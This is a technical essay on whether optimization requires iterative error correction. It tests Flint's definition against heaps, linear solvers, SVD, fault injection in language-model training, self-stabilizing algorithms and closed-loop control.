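The first was a heap, a tree of numbers in which each is at least as large as those directly beneath it. A heap might have 9 at the top, 7 and 8 below it, then 3 and 5 below the 7, and 6 and 2 below the 8. The numbers improve along any path from the bottom to the top, such as 3, 7, 9. Wentworth suggested that one could think of such a path as "time", but not of each level as a moment, because there is no natural way to compare whole sets of numbers.

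The heap is a weak counterexample. A finished heap shows only that values can improve along something other than time. Nothing in it moves, and few people would say that a stored arrangement of numbers is optimizing. A program that builds a heap can take seven different numbers in any of their 5,040 arrangements and turn them into one of the 80 that qualify as heaps. But that is a process in time with a target set smaller than its set of starting states, which is the kind of process Flint has in mind.

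Wentworth's second example was a distributed optimizer, which tests many options in parallel and then selects the best. *Iterative RandOpt*, a blog post about training language models, describes a real method of this type called RandOpt. It makes copies of a model, adds random noise to their weights, tests them on a task and keeps the best performers. No copy depends on another's results, and the developers call the method "iteration-free".

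They also built an iterative version. It combines the best copies, trains a single model to imitate the combination, and then starts guessing again from that model. With a language model called OLMo-3-7B, it scored 92.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and beat three established training methods that used the same amount of computing. The developers named this version Iterative RandOpt, which suggests that they don't consider all optimization iterative.

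RandOpt is a better example for Wentworth than the heap, because it plainly does something and its developers regard it as optimization. It takes time, but it has no current estimate that improves along the way. It can still withstand some interference. Ruining a copy that would have scored badly anyway doesn't change the selection, though a false high score could cause a poor copy to be selected.

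The third example was constraint propagation, which solves a problem by ruling out possibilities. Suppose x, y and z are whole numbers from 1 to 3 and x < y < z. Since x is below y, x cannot be 3 and y cannot be 1. Since y is below z, y cannot be 3 either. That leaves y = 2, so x = 1 and z = 3. The program never guesses and would reach the same result if it applied the rules in a different order. To use the method for optimization, a programmer can add the constraint that the objective must be better than the best value found so far.

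This process does have a direction in time, because the list of possibilities gets shorter, but it can recover from only some errors. If someone puts y = 1 back on the list, the program can rule it out again when it rechecks the constraints. But no rule will restore y = 2 if someone deletes it, so the program will wrongly report that the problem has no solution.

Wentworth counted the simplex algorithm as a form of constraint propagation, but it is a poor example of optimization without improvement over time. George Dantzig devised it in 1947 for linear programming, where the objective and constraints are linear. In its standard form, it moves from one corner of the region of allowed choices to a neighbouring corner with a better value. Suppose the task is to maximize 3x + 2y, where neither variable can be negative, x can be at most 3, and x + y can be at most 4. Starting from (0, 0), the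 method goes to (3, 0) and then to (3, 1), and the objective rises from 0 to 9 to 11. Some steps in larger problems leave the value unchanged, but the method still stores the current corner as a guess and refines it.

He made the same claim about markets more generally. Economists can write down the conditions for market equilibrium without mentioning time, and in that form the market resembles the one-shot solver. In a real market, though, sellers raise prices when goods run short and lower them when goods pile up, which looks much more like the iterative methods Flint describes.

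### Does a running program supply the missing starting point?

In a later discussion of Demski's essay, Wentworth wrote that some optimizers are not iterative, and that some do not even have an initial point to compare the result with. Another commenter asked why the initial state of the program, or of the computer running it, could not serve as that point. A computer passes through a sequence of states whenever it runs a program, so even a one-shot solver has a trajectory.

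Wentworth replied that, as he understood Flint's definition, the target set must lie inside the set of starting states. In the solver's case, he said, the two sets might not overlap at all.

His reply works if the states are mathematical objects. Gradient descent improves on an initial number, so its guesses and its answer belong to the same space. The solver starts with a formula and ends with a pair of numbers, so we can't measure how far its starting state is from the answer, (2, 1).

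It does not work for the physical description that Flint insists on. The solver's initial and final states are then both arrangements of the same computer's atoms. At the start, the formula is in memory and the program is about to run, and at the end, the answer is in memory and the program has halted. People may not normally start the program from the final state, but Flint can add that state to the basin because a halted computer that already holds the answer will keep holding it, at least while the power stays on. The target set then lies inside the basin, as the definition requires.

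The basin can also be much larger than the target set. Before the solver runs, the memory cells that will hold its answer can contain anything, because the program will overwrite them, so many starting states lead to x = 2, y = 1. But a program that adds 2 and 2 and stores the result also overwrites whatever was in memory, and nobody thinks it is optimizing. If going from many starting states to a few final ones were enough, nearly every program that finishes its task would count as optimizing.

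Flint's definition also requires the computer to reach its target after someone interferes partway through. Whether the solver does so depends on what the interference changes. If someone alters the cells reserved for the answer before the program writes to them, it still prints x = 2, y = 1. If someone changes the 5 in 2x + y − 5 to an 8 before the program solves the equations, it prints x = 4, y = 0 and halts.

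## Do iterative methods recover from errors, and do noniterative ones fail to?

An iterative method would do no better after that last change. With an 8 in place of the 5, the computer is solving a different problem, and gradient descent would converge to x = 4, y = 0, the same answer the algebra gives. When comparing the two kinds of method, we therefore have to specify what the error changes.

Flint is roughly right that an error ruins Gaussian elimination. He also wrote that if someone flips a bit (one of the 0s and 1s that encode a number in memory) during an SVD, the iteration drives the error back to zero, but that claim is mostly wrong.

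### One problem solved in two ways

Consider the objective function 2x² + xy + 1.5y² − x − 2y. In matrix notation it is ½vᵀAv − bᵀv, where v = (x, y), A = [[4, 1], [1, 3]] and b = (1, 2). Its graph is a bowl, and its lowest point is where both slopes are zero:

4x + y = 1

x + 3y = 2

The solution is (1/11, 7/11), or about (0.091, 0.636).

Gaussian elimination subtracts a quarter of the first equation from the second, which leaves 2.75y = 1.75. This gives y = 7/11, and the first equation then gives x = 1/11. If a fault adds 2 to the 1.75 just after the subtraction, the program divides 3.75 by 2.75 and prints (−1/11, 15/11). The objective at this point is 1/22, which is worse than its value of zero at (0, 0).

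Flint is right that elimination doesn't recover, but the error need not grow. The fault added 2, and the answer is off by only 8/11 in y and 2/11 in x. The size of the error depends on the equations. For x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001, elimination leaves 0.001y = 0.001, and a fault that adds just 0.001 to the right-hand side changes y from 1 to 2. Such equations are called ill-conditioned, meaning that a slight change in the data changes the solution a lot. Some faults have no effect because they change a number the program no longer needs, such as the coefficient of x in the second equation after the subtraction.

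Gauss–Seidel iteration solves the same two equations by refining a guess. In each sweep, it solves the first equation for x using the current y, and then the second for y using the new x:

x ← (1 − y)/4, then y ← (2 − x)/3

Each update moves to the lowest point of the bowl along one direction, so the method both solves the equations and minimizes the objective. The table shows what happens if a fault adds 2 to y after the second sweep.

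| Sweep | Undisturbed run (x, y) | Disturbed run (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.2500, 0.5833) | (0.2500, 0.5833) |
| 2 | (0.1042, 0.6319) | (0.1042, 0.6319), then y becomes 2.6319 |
| 3 | (0.0920, 0.6360) | (−0.4080, 0.8027) |
| 4 | (0.0910, 0.6363) | (0.0493, 0.6502) |
| 5 | (0.0909, 0.6364) | (0.0874, 0.6375) |
| 6 | (0.0909, 0.6364) | (0.0906, 0.6365) |
| 7 | (0.0909, 0.6364) | (0.0909, 0.6364) |

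An error of e in y causes an error of −e/4 in x, which then causes an error of e/12 in y. Each sweep therefore shrinks the error twelvefold, and the fault adds two sweeps. *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* (2018) presents a tool for proving that programs tolerate faults and applies it to the closely related Jacobi method. That method recovers for the same reason as the square-root program. The number of extra iterations grows only with the logarithm of the error. In the Gauss–Seidel example, an error a million times larger would add only five or six more sweeps.

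### Four places an error can strike

The proof for the Jacobi method assumes that faults don't change the matrix A, but recovering the right answer also requires that they don't change b. Suppose a fault adds 2 to the second entry of b in memory, so the second equation becomes x + 3y = 4. Gauss–Seidel iteration then converges to (−1/11, 15/11), the same wrong answer that the damaged elimination gave. If someone then moved the estimate toward the right answer, the iteration would bring it back to the wrong one.

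The two wrong answers match because elimination gets 1.75 by subtracting 0.25 from the second entry of b, and adding 2 after a subtraction has the same effect as adding it before. Luk and Park (1986), in *An Analysis Of Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance Techniques*, showed that in several direct methods, including a version of Gaussian elimination, a momentary error can be represented as a simple change to the original data, whenever it occurs. After an error partway through, a direct method therefore solves a slightly different problem correctly.

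An error can also change the program's code. If the minus sign in y ← (2 − x)/3 becomes a plus, the iteration settles at (1/13, 9/13) instead of the solution. If the processor makes that mistake in only one sweep, the iteration recovers, because the mistake changes only the estimate, not the code.

| What the error changes | Gaussian elimination | Gauss–Seidel iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | Has none | Recovers |
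| Intermediate result | Wrong answer, if the program still needs the number | Recovers |
| Problem data | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| Code, permanently | Usually a wrong answer | Usually a wrong answer |

The methods differ only in the first two rows. Elimination has no estimate that an error could damage. It replaces the problem data with intermediate results, so an error in those results changes the problem that the program solves from then on. Gauss–Seidel iteration uses the original A and b in every sweep.

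Even with intact data and code, an iterative method may not converge. If the program takes the same two equations in the opposite order, it solves x + 3y = 2 for x and 4x + y = 1 for y. The updates become x ← 2 − 3y and y ← 1 − 4x, and each sweep multiplies the error by twelve. From (0, 0), the estimate goes to (2, −7) and then (23, −91). Gaussian elimination gives the right answer in either order.

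### An iterative method that doesn't recover

The conjugate gradient method is a standard iterative method for large problems of this type. It is a Krylov subspace method, and Kalantzis, Squillante and Wu (2025) point out in *Stable Iterative Solvers for Ill-conditioned Linear Systems* that such methods can diverge. The conjugate gradient method also has a weakness when a fault corrupts its current estimate.

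Besides the estimate v, the method stores a search direction and a residual, r = b − Av, which measures how far v is from satisfying the equations. Each step moves v along the search direction and then updates r by subtracting the change in Av that the move should have caused. This avoids multiplying A by v again.

In the example, the method starts at (0, 0), moves to (0.25, 0.5) and reaches the exact answer at the second step. If a fault adds 2 to y after the first step, the second step still makes the same move, because the program computes it from the stored residual r and the search direction alone. The estimate ends up at about (0.091, 2.636). The stored residual is now zero, so the program stops with y still wrong by exactly 2.

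Yet the program would have found the right answer if it had started at (0.25, 2.5), because it calculates the residual from the estimate at the start of a run. Reaching the target from any first guess therefore doesn't guarantee recovery when something changes the estimate partway through. Kosoy's argument that a basin already guarantees recovery still holds if the state includes everything the program stores, because an altered estimate paired with an out-of-date residual is then a state outside the basin.

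Sao and Vuduc (2013), in *Self-stabilizing iterative solvers*, modified the conjugate gradient method to remove this weakness. They took the idea of self-stabilization from research on networks of computers, where a self-stabilizing system reaches a valid state from any state within a finite number of steps. This is close to Flint's idea of an optimizing system with an unlimited basin, though a valid state need only be one from which the solver will converge, and it may still be far from the answer.

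Their version occasionally recalculates the residual from v, A and b. In the example, a correction step just after the fault moves the estimate to about (0.791, 2.036), and the next ordinary step reaches (1/11, 7/11). *Resiliency in Numerical Algorithm Design for Extreme Scale Simulations* (2020) explains that the correction step recalculates the residual and similar quantities at regular intervals, typically every ten iterations or so, without checking for errors.

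In a later summary of the work, Sao and Vuduc say they can prove convergence if the faults are temporary, the correction happens often enough, and a small fraction of the computation is guaranteed reliable. A programmer can meet the last condition on faulty hardware by doing the correction's arithmetic twice and repeating it until the two results agree.

Sao and Vuduc also modified steepest descent, a form of gradient descent that chooses the best length for each step. For a quadratic objective, the residual is the downhill slope, and a program can either recalculate it from the estimate at every step or update the old value. Without faults, both approaches produce the same sequence of estimates, apart from rounding. If a fault changes the estimate, only the program that recalculates the residual recovers. Flint's program for √2 also recalculates the slope at every step.

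This makes it harder to define optimization by error correction. The two programs use the same method on the same problem and print the same answer, yet only one would be an optimizing system with respect to damaged estimates. Flint could reply that his definition applies to physical systems, and that these are two different ones. But they differ in how a programmer chose to save some arithmetic, and few people would expect that choice to determine whether a program optimizes.

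Users of large computing clusters rely on the kind of recovery that interests Flint. When a whole machine fails, part of the current estimate may be lost. One remedy, according to *How to Make the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method Resilient* (2019), is to replace the missing numbers with an approximation and restart the solver from there. This works for iterative linear solvers in general, because a restarted solver recalculates its residual, but it doesn't work for a half-finished elimination.

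### Does an SVD recover?

The SVD finds a matrix's singular values, which are the amounts by which the matrix stretches space in certain perpendicular directions. For A, they are about 4.618 and 2.382.

LAPACK, the library of linear algebra routines NumPy and many other packages rely on, calculates singular values in two stages. The first is direct, meaning it takes a fixed number of steps, and it turns the matrix into one with the same singular values and with zeros everywhere except on the diagonal and just above it. In one of LAPACK's main routines, the second stage is a loop that shrinks the numbers above the diagonal until they are negligible, leaving the singular values on the diagonal. NumPy uses a different routine, which splits the simplified matrix into smaller problems and merges their solutions. Both routines overwrite the matrix as they go, and neither uses the original again.

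Suppose the loop has nearly finished with A, so memory holds 4.618 and 2.382 on the diagonal and almost zero above it. A fault then adds 2 to the number above the diagonal. The loop drives that number back to zero, much as Flint said, but in doing so it changes the diagonal to 5.140 and 2.140, which are the singular values of a different matrix.

The loop cannot undo this fault, because its steps don't change the sum of the squares of all the entries. That sum was 27 for A, and the fault raised it to 31. If the fault instead adds 2 to the 2.382, there is nothing left to shrink, and the loop stops with 4.618 and 4.382. The first stage cannot undo a fault either, because its steps also preserve the sum of squares, and the second stage then works on the wrong matrix.

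The SVD is therefore much more like Gaussian elimination than Flint suggests. Both replace the problem data with something simpler, so an error along the way usually changes the problem. Flint's polynomial example has the same weakness, because the eigenvalue routine NumPy uses also overwrites the matrix.

Flint's claim is true of some other ways of calculating singular values. Power iteration finds the largest singular value of A by repeatedly multiplying almost any starting vector by A and rescaling the result. The vector's direction converges, and each multiplication roughly halves a small error in the direction. Because the method doesn't change A, correcting an error in the vector normally takes only a few more multiplications.

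### Direct methods that correct errors

Some versions of Gaussian elimination can also recover from an error in an intermediate result. In *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, Huang and Abraham (1984) gave every row and column of a matrix a checksum, the sum of its entries. They proved that several operations preserve these checksums, including matrix multiplication and LU decomposition, which is how computers usually carry out elimination.

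The same bookkeeping works for the two equations in the example:

| | x | y | Right-hand side | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First equation | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Second equation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The program eliminates x from the second row as before, and from the bottom row by subtracting 5/4 of the first. Without a fault, both rows are now 0, 2.75, 1.75, 4.5. If a fault changes the 1.75 in the second row to 3.75, the row's first three numbers add up to 6.5 instead of 4.5, so one of its numbers is wrong. The bottom row should equal the sum of the equations still to be solved. Only one is left, so the two rows should match. They differ only in the right-hand side, so that is the damaged number. The program has no guess to refine, but it can subtract 2 from that number and continue to the correct answer.

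Huang and Abraham designed the scheme for machines with many processors, one of which might fail. The traditional protection was to do everything three times and take a majority vote. Checksums add only about 1/n to the hardware needed to multiply n × n matrices on a grid of processors. The scheme corrects one wrong entry at a time and must ignore small discrepancies caused by rounding. *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*, by Turmon, Granat and colleagues, applies checksum tests to the results of common numerical routines, where it is also hard to set a tolerance that catches real faults without raising false alarms.

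Another remedy, iterative refinement, starts by checking the finished answer against the original equations. Substituting the damaged answer (−1/11, 15/11) into the second equation gives 4 instead of 2, so the residual is (0, −2). Solving the equations again with this residual on the right-hand side gives a correction of (2/11, −8/11), and adding it to the damaged answer gives (1/11, 7/11).

Refinement is an iterative method that uses a direct one in each round. To save work, programs normally reuse the simplified equations from the original elimination. The method can tolerate some damage to these equations. If a fault has changed the stored 2.75 to 3.75, each round still shrinks the error in y to 4/15 of its size, but if the fault has changed it to 0.75, each round makes the error 8/3 times as large. *Stable iterative refinement algorithms for solving linear systems* (2023) lists this as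 one of two causes of divergence, the other being ill-conditioned equations, and proposes scaling each correction by the amount that helps most. Oboril and Tahoori (2011), in *Numerical Defect Correction as an Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance Technique for Iterative Solvers*, used a closely related technique to protect solvers from faults.

Gauss–Seidel iteration recovers from a damaged estimate but the ordinary conjugate gradient method doesn't, although both are iterative. A damaged intermediate result ruins plain elimination, but elimination with checksums can repair the damage, although both versions are direct. In every case of recovery, the program still has an intact record of what the answer depends on, either in the original data or in a checksum, and uses it after the fault.

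### How common are direct methods?

Flint's remark that noniterative optimization is extremely rare does not hold for linear equations. Grcar writes in *Mathematicians of Gaussian Elimination* that Gaussian elimination is universally known as "the" method for solving them.

NumPy's elimination routine comes from LAPACK. LAPACK also has a direct routine that does about half the arithmetic when the matrix is symmetric and the objective is bowl-shaped, as in the example. LAPACK's basic least-squares routine is also direct.

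The instability Flint criticized in elimination normally involves rounding errors, which are tiny and occur in almost every calculation. Errors from flipped bits are rare but can be enormous. Urschel writes in *Numerical Stability in Gaussian Elimination* that understanding the stability of algorithms became urgent when computers arrived in the 1940s.

Elimination can be unstable if it takes the equations in the wrong order. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to solve 0.0001x + y = 1 and x + y = 2, where the true values of x and y are both very close to 1. Subtracting 10,000 times the first equation from the second gives −9,999y = −9,998, which rounds to −10,000y = −10,000. So y = 1, and the first equation then gives x = 0, which is badly wrong. If the computer swaps the two equations first, it gets x = 1 and y = 1. LAPACK's elimination routine makes such swaps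 automatically. Mathematicians have constructed matrices on which rounding errors still grow enormously despite the swaps, but these hardly ever turn up in practice.

Direct methods are also common inside iterative ones. Newton's method approximates the objective near the current estimate by a quadratic function, jumps to the lowest point of that function and repeats. Finding the lowest point means solving a set of linear equations, which programs often do by elimination or a similar direct method. If a fault ruins one of these solutions, the estimate jumps to the wrong place. The direct solver doesn't correct this error, but the next Newton step starts from the new estimate, so the method recovers if that estimate is still in the basin.

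Flint's argument is stronger for polynomial equations of degree five or higher, because Abel proved that they have no general formula using only arithmetic and roots. The function x⁶/6 − x²/2 − x has its lowest point at about x = 1.167, where its slope, x⁵ − x − 1, is zero. Galois theory shows that nobody can write the exact value of x using only whole numbers, arithmetic and roots.

Abel's theorem also explains why the SVD needs iteration. For any polynomial, one can write down a matrix whose eigenvalues are the polynomial's roots. A procedure that found the eigenvalues of every matrix in a fixed number of arithmetic operations and root extractions would therefore give the formula that Abel ruled out. Singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of a related matrix, and for the same reason, no such procedure can compute them for large matrices in general.

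Iterative methods are also useful when a system is too large for elimination. Elimination on n equations takes about ⅔n³ arithmetic operations, so doubling the number of variables multiplies the work by eight. Solving a million equations that each contain every variable would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and storing the coefficients would take about 8 terabytes of memory. Iterative methods can often reach a good approximation with far less computation and memory.

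Direct methods are therefore routine for linear equations and quadratic objectives, but rare or impossible for most other problems. Flint's remark fits training neural networks, which may have billions of weights and no formula for the best ones.

### Hardware errors in neural network training

Large training runs test whether iterative methods recover from errors. Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Meta attributed six interruptions in a 54-day training run to it, and Google estimated that it affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

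Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, caused such errors deliberately by flipping bits in the inputs to a graphics chip's multiplications while training small language models. After 1,000 steps without faults, their smallest model, with 60 million weights, had a loss of 4.30 (loss measures how badly a model predicts text). With one damaging type of fault at every step, the loss was 7.38. It was 4.77 with faults in one step out of ten, 4.33 with faults in one out of a hundred, and 4.30 again with faults in one out of a thousand.

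The paper attributes the pattern to how much time training has to recover between faults. The experiment used much higher fault rates than occur on real hardware, so it shows how recovery fails but not how often it does in practice.

One of their faults stopped training altogether. They used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, which divides its running average of the slope by the square root of its running average of the squared slope. One corrupted slope was so large that the second average became infinite. Each later step keeps 99.9% of that average, so it stays infinite and the updates calculated from the slopes are zero. As with the conjugate gradient method, the lasting damage was to a number stored alongside the estimate. Training stopped this way only when the researchers switched off gradient clipping, a common precaution that scales down unusually large slopes.

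Clipping did not remove all the damage. In runs of 10,000 steps, with a fault starting about once every hundred steps, the final loss of a model with 1.3 billion weights rose from 3.26 to 3.34. Across the three model sizes that Altenbernd and colleagues tested, the faults set training back by as much progress as a normal run made in its last 3,000 to 4,000 steps. They then added a check for sudden jumps in the size of the updates and redid any suspicious step. The loss returned to 3.26, and the check added about 1% to the running time. They did not inject new faults while a step was being redone, which made the repair easier. The repair came from detecting the error and redoing the work, as in Huang and Abraham's scheme, and not from training's own tendency to converge.

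The size of an error's initial effect poorly predicts its lasting effect. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the outputs of different parts of two small language models during 1% of training steps. Faults in most parts of the forward pass, the stage in which the model makes its predictions, caused large jumps in loss that later steps gradually removed. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model draws on, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end of training.

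These experiments covered only about 800 to 950 training steps, so the differences might have faded in a longer run. The differences may also have been small. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass hardly affected the final loss, but their fault-free runs varied by about 0.006. Xia and colleagues could detect much smaller effects because they compared their results with repeated fault-free runs that ended within 0.0005 of one another.

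In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real faults instead of simulated ones. A cloud company lent them 15 servers that had failed its tests, and they trained identical models on each of these and on a healthy server. They set up the calculations so that healthy servers gave exactly the same results, so any difference came from a fault. When they reset the weights to the correct values after every step, the faults never changed the gradients by more than 5.1%.

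Without the resets, the loss during initial training stayed almost identical to the healthy server's, but the weights drifted steadily away. On one server, the faults had no effect on the weights until step 450, after which the weights quickly diverged. The weights drifted at similar rates on most of the servers, even though some servers made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues concluded that the faults only set training on a different path, and that the shape of the objective function caused most of the drift after that.

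Whether training recovered therefore depends on the target. If the target is the exact weights an undisturbed run would have produced, training failed to correct even small errors, but if it is any weights with a similarly low loss, training still reached it. Flint's definition permits either target, as it did with the billiard balls.

Ma and colleagues also trained an existing model further on sets of exam-style questions. On one set, the model from the healthy server answered 90.8% correctly, and 14 of the 15 faulty servers produced models that scored within about a percentage point of this. On a few servers, the loss jumped partway through training and then settled. On the other faulty server, the loss jumped near the end, too late for the model to recover, and the model got every question wrong.

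## Does a one-shot solver qualify as part of a larger system?

Flint's definition applies to whole physical systems, so the solver's lack of a current estimate does not by itself rule it out. A defender of the definition can widen the system until it includes something that recovers from perturbations. The nearest candidate is the memory that receives the answer.

### The output registers

Wentworth's solver overwrites whatever was in the memory reserved for its answer. For the objective x² + xy + y² − 5x − 4y, it can finish by writing 2 and 1 into two registers (small storage cells). If each has 64 bits, the two registers can start in any of 2¹²⁸ states but always end in the same one, so the basin is far larger than the target set.

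Qualifying this way is too easy. A reader of Flint's essay observed that a program that keeps setting a variable to zero gets a bigger basin if the variable is given more bits. Likewise, replacing the solver's registers with 128-bit ones would square the number of possible starting contents without making the problem harder.

Flint could object that erasing a change is different from correcting it. In *The ground of optimization*, he notes that overwriting a variable in ordinary code sometimes has no effect because nothing uses it, whereas changing the estimate in his square-root program alters every later step. But his definition covers only where a system ends up, not how it gets there, and in some cases correcting and erasing are the same.

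In the iterative method for the farmer's fence, each step changes the width w by a quarter of the slope, which halves the error. The most effective step would be half the slope, which replaces any estimate with the answer, because w + ½(20 − 2w) = 10 for every w.

The timing of a change matters more. The solver overwrites any change made to a register before it writes there, but it doesn't correct changes made afterwards. If someone replaces the 2 with a 7 after the program has halted, the 7 stays.

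Gradient descent also can't correct its estimate once the program has left its loop. A halted computer with a wrong estimate lies outside Flint's basin of attraction, since it is no longer running the algorithm. The marble, by contrast, still rolls back if someone nudges it after it has come to rest.

One of Flint's statements of the definition allows for this because it covers only perturbations "during the optimization process". Gradient descent is therefore not disqualified for failing to recover after it stops, but neither are the solver's registers.

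### Running the solver again

Suppose a programmer puts the solver in an endless loop. On each pass, the program copies the problem data into working memory, solves the equations there and writes the answer to the output registers. It has to work on a copy because elimination overwrites the equations.

When the program solves 4x + y = 1 and x + 3y = 2, a fault partway through a run can make it write (−1/11, 15/11) instead of (1/11, 7/11). But the next run starts from the original equations and replaces the wrong answer with the right one, so the error is gone by the end of that run, however large the fault was.

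The loop recovers only if the code and problem data stay intact and the program keeps running. A flipped bit could make the program jump to an instruction that halts it. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that restarts a computer when it stops sending regular signals.

The program could also check the stored answer and recalculate it only when necessary. *Self-Stabilizing Programs* describes self-checking programs, which either return the correct output or warn that it may be wrong, and self-stabilizing programs, which act to recover from irregular states. The program can substitute its answer into the original equations, as iterative refinement does, and run the elimination again if the equations don't hold. For a thousand equations, the check takes about 2 million arithmetic operations, while solving them takes about 670 million.

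The looped solver meets Flint's definition because the right answer ends up in the registers whatever its working memory contains at the start, and returns there after a disturbance. But repetition gives this kind of recovery to almost any program with fixed data, including one that adds 2 and 2, so the recovery cannot be why people call the solver an optimizer and the adding program a calculator.

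### Self-stabilization and halting

The loop is a simple case of self-stabilization, the idea that Sao and Vuduc borrowed for their linear solvers. Dijkstra introduced it in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974) for networks of machines that can each read only their own state and their neighbours' states. A machine may change its state, or "move", when these states satisfy a condition. The designer chooses which states of the whole network count as legitimate, and any move from a legitimate state must lead to another legitimate state.

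Dijkstra called a network self-stabilizing if, whatever state it starts in and whichever available move comes next, some machine can always move and the network reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves.

One of his examples is a ring of machines that take turns, perhaps to use a shared printer. In a ring of three machines, A, B and C, each stores 0, 1 or 2. A can move when its number equals C's, and it then adds 1, going from 2 back to 0. B can move when its number differs from A's, and it then copies A's number. C does the same with B's number. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine can move.

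Suppose a fault leaves the ring at 0, 1, 0, so that all three machines can move. If A moves first, the numbers become 1, 1, 0 and only C can move. If B moves first, they become 0, 0, 0 and only A can move. If C moves first, they become 0, 1, 1 and only B can move. In each case the ring is in order again after one move, and the turn then passes from machine to machine forever.

A program that has halted fails Dijkstra's definition immediately, because it can't make another move. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Self-Stabilization and Recovery*, a set of lecture notes, proves the same result for a looser definition, under which the system only has to behave correctly from some point onward. The proof is easy to follow with Wentworth's solver:

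1. Let the solver run on the original objective until it halts with the answer (2, 1).
2. Give another computer the same program but an objective with 8x in place of 5x, so the right answer is (4, 0).
3. Suppose a fault puts the second computer's working memory into the state in which the first computer halted.

The second computer now holds (2, 1) and will never change it. Gradient descent fails for the same reason if it stops. The only exception is a program for which a single output is always correct. A program that only has to report √2, for example, could have the digits written into its code, which faults cannot change under the proof's assumptions.

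A system can settle without halting. *Self-Stabilizing Silent Disjunction in an Anonymous Network* describes "silent" algorithms, which bring a network to a state where the stored values stop changing. The machines still respond if a later fault alters a value, whereas a halted program would not.

The lecture notes also credit Awerbuch and colleagues with showing, in 1991, that one can make any algorithm self-stabilizing by constantly recomputing its results. If the original algorithm takes a fixed number of rounds, each machine runs one copy of itself for each round. Every copy keeps repeating its round, using the current results from the previous round's copies. After the faults stop, the first round's results become correct because they depend only on the protected input, then the second round's do, and so on. Recovery takes no longer than computing the answer from scratch.

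For the equations 4x + y = 1 and x + 3y = 2, this method turns elimination into three calculations that run in parallel. One subtracts a quarter of the first equation from the second, another solves the simplified equation for y, and the last computes x as (1 − y)/4. At each clock tick, all three use the values from the previous tick. Suppose a fault scrambles everything except the code and the original equations.

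| Beat | Simplified equation | y | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (scrambled) | 2y = −6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2.75y = 1.75 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.75y = 1.75 | 0.636 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.75y = 1.75 | 0.636 | 0.091 |

The program has the right answer after three beats. It did not get there by improving a guess, because the first beat moved y further from its correct value and the second did the same to x. A noniterative method can therefore correct errors in its working memory if it repeats its steps indefinitely.

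The lecture notes add that the construction doesn't work for algorithms that draw new random numbers, because their output would keep changing. RandOpt, which tests random changes to a language model's weights, would select different copies on each run. The notes' remedy is to fix the random numbers in advance and store them as part of the program.

### Acting on the answer

People usually act on a solver's answer. If the farmer builds the enclosure 10 metres wide, as a program calculated, and a cow later knocks over a post, the farmer puts it back. The farmer, the fence and the printed answer together meet Flint's definition, much as the builders and their blueprint do. But the solver had finished before the farmer put in the first post, and the farmer would maintain a badly planned fence just as reliably.

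Flint would probably refuse to say which part of this system does the optimizing. But on Shah's account, an object solves a task if adding it turns its surroundings into an optimizing system for that task. The solver gets some credit on this account because it determines where the posts should go.

The solver plays a larger part if the person consults it again after something goes wrong. Suppose a barge has to travel 12 kilometres in three hours, and the fuel it burns each hour is proportional to the square of the distance the crew aims to cover in that hour. The crew uses the least fuel by dividing the remaining distance equally among the remaining hours, which means aiming for 4 kilometres in each. In the first hour, a headwind slows the barge and it travels only 2 kilometres.

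A crew working in open loop follows the original plan without checking the results. It aims for 4 kilometres in each of the last two hours and ends up 2 kilometres short. A crew working in closed loop measures the barge's position and runs the solver again. With 10 kilometres and two hours left, the new plan is 5 kilometres an hour, and the barge arrives on time but burns 66 units of fuel instead of 48.

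Model predictive control is a general form of this closed-loop method, and engineers use it to run systems such as chemical plants. At each step, the controller measures the state of the system and uses a mathematical model to plan the best sequence of actions for some period ahead. It carries out only the first action, then measures and plans again. The planning period usually moves forward with the clock, whereas the barge's planning period shrinks as its deadline approaches.

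A direct method can calculate each plan if the model is linear, the cost function is quadratic, and nothing limits the actions. If there are limits, such as a top speed, the controller usually needs an iterative solver. In both cases, the system recovers because the controller measures what has happened and plans again from there.

Closed-loop control doesn't correct every error. If the model omits a current that pushes the barge back 1 kilometre every hour, the closed-loop crew aims for 4 kilometres in the first hour, 4.5 in the second and 5.5 in the third, and finishes 1 kilometre short. It makes up for the losses of the first two hours but has no time left to make up for the last. An open-loop crew would finish 3 kilometres short.

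Demski makes a similar distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A chess program searches many possible moves, plays one, waits for the reply and then searches again. The search is a selection process inside a control process. Demski judges the search by how well it picks options within its model, and the controller by what happens in the real world. He also suggests that a guided missile probably plans with explicit formulas and does no searching, though he says he isn't sure how real missiles work.

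By Demski's standards, the barge's solver did its job even on the open-loop trip, because it found the cheapest plan for the problem it received. The crew's failure to get the barge to its destination was a failure of control. Wentworth's claim that a one-shot solver optimizes is about finding the best option, while Flint's definition is about steering the world. A solver can find the best option even when nobody is steering.

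Flint's examples are compatible with an optimizing system containing a one-pass calculation. He says a program that recognizes faces with a feed-forward neural network, which processes each image in a single pass, is not an optimizing system. But he suggests a self-driving car may still reach its destination after someone moves it to another part of the road. Such a car can run a feed-forward network on each new camera image. The network's output helps the car recover, although the network itself does not correct errors.

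### Robustness in the Game of Life

A larger system can also qualify if it succeeds from many different starting points, with no outside interference once it is running. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar took this approach in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, where they precisely defined Flint's idea of robustness. In the game, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

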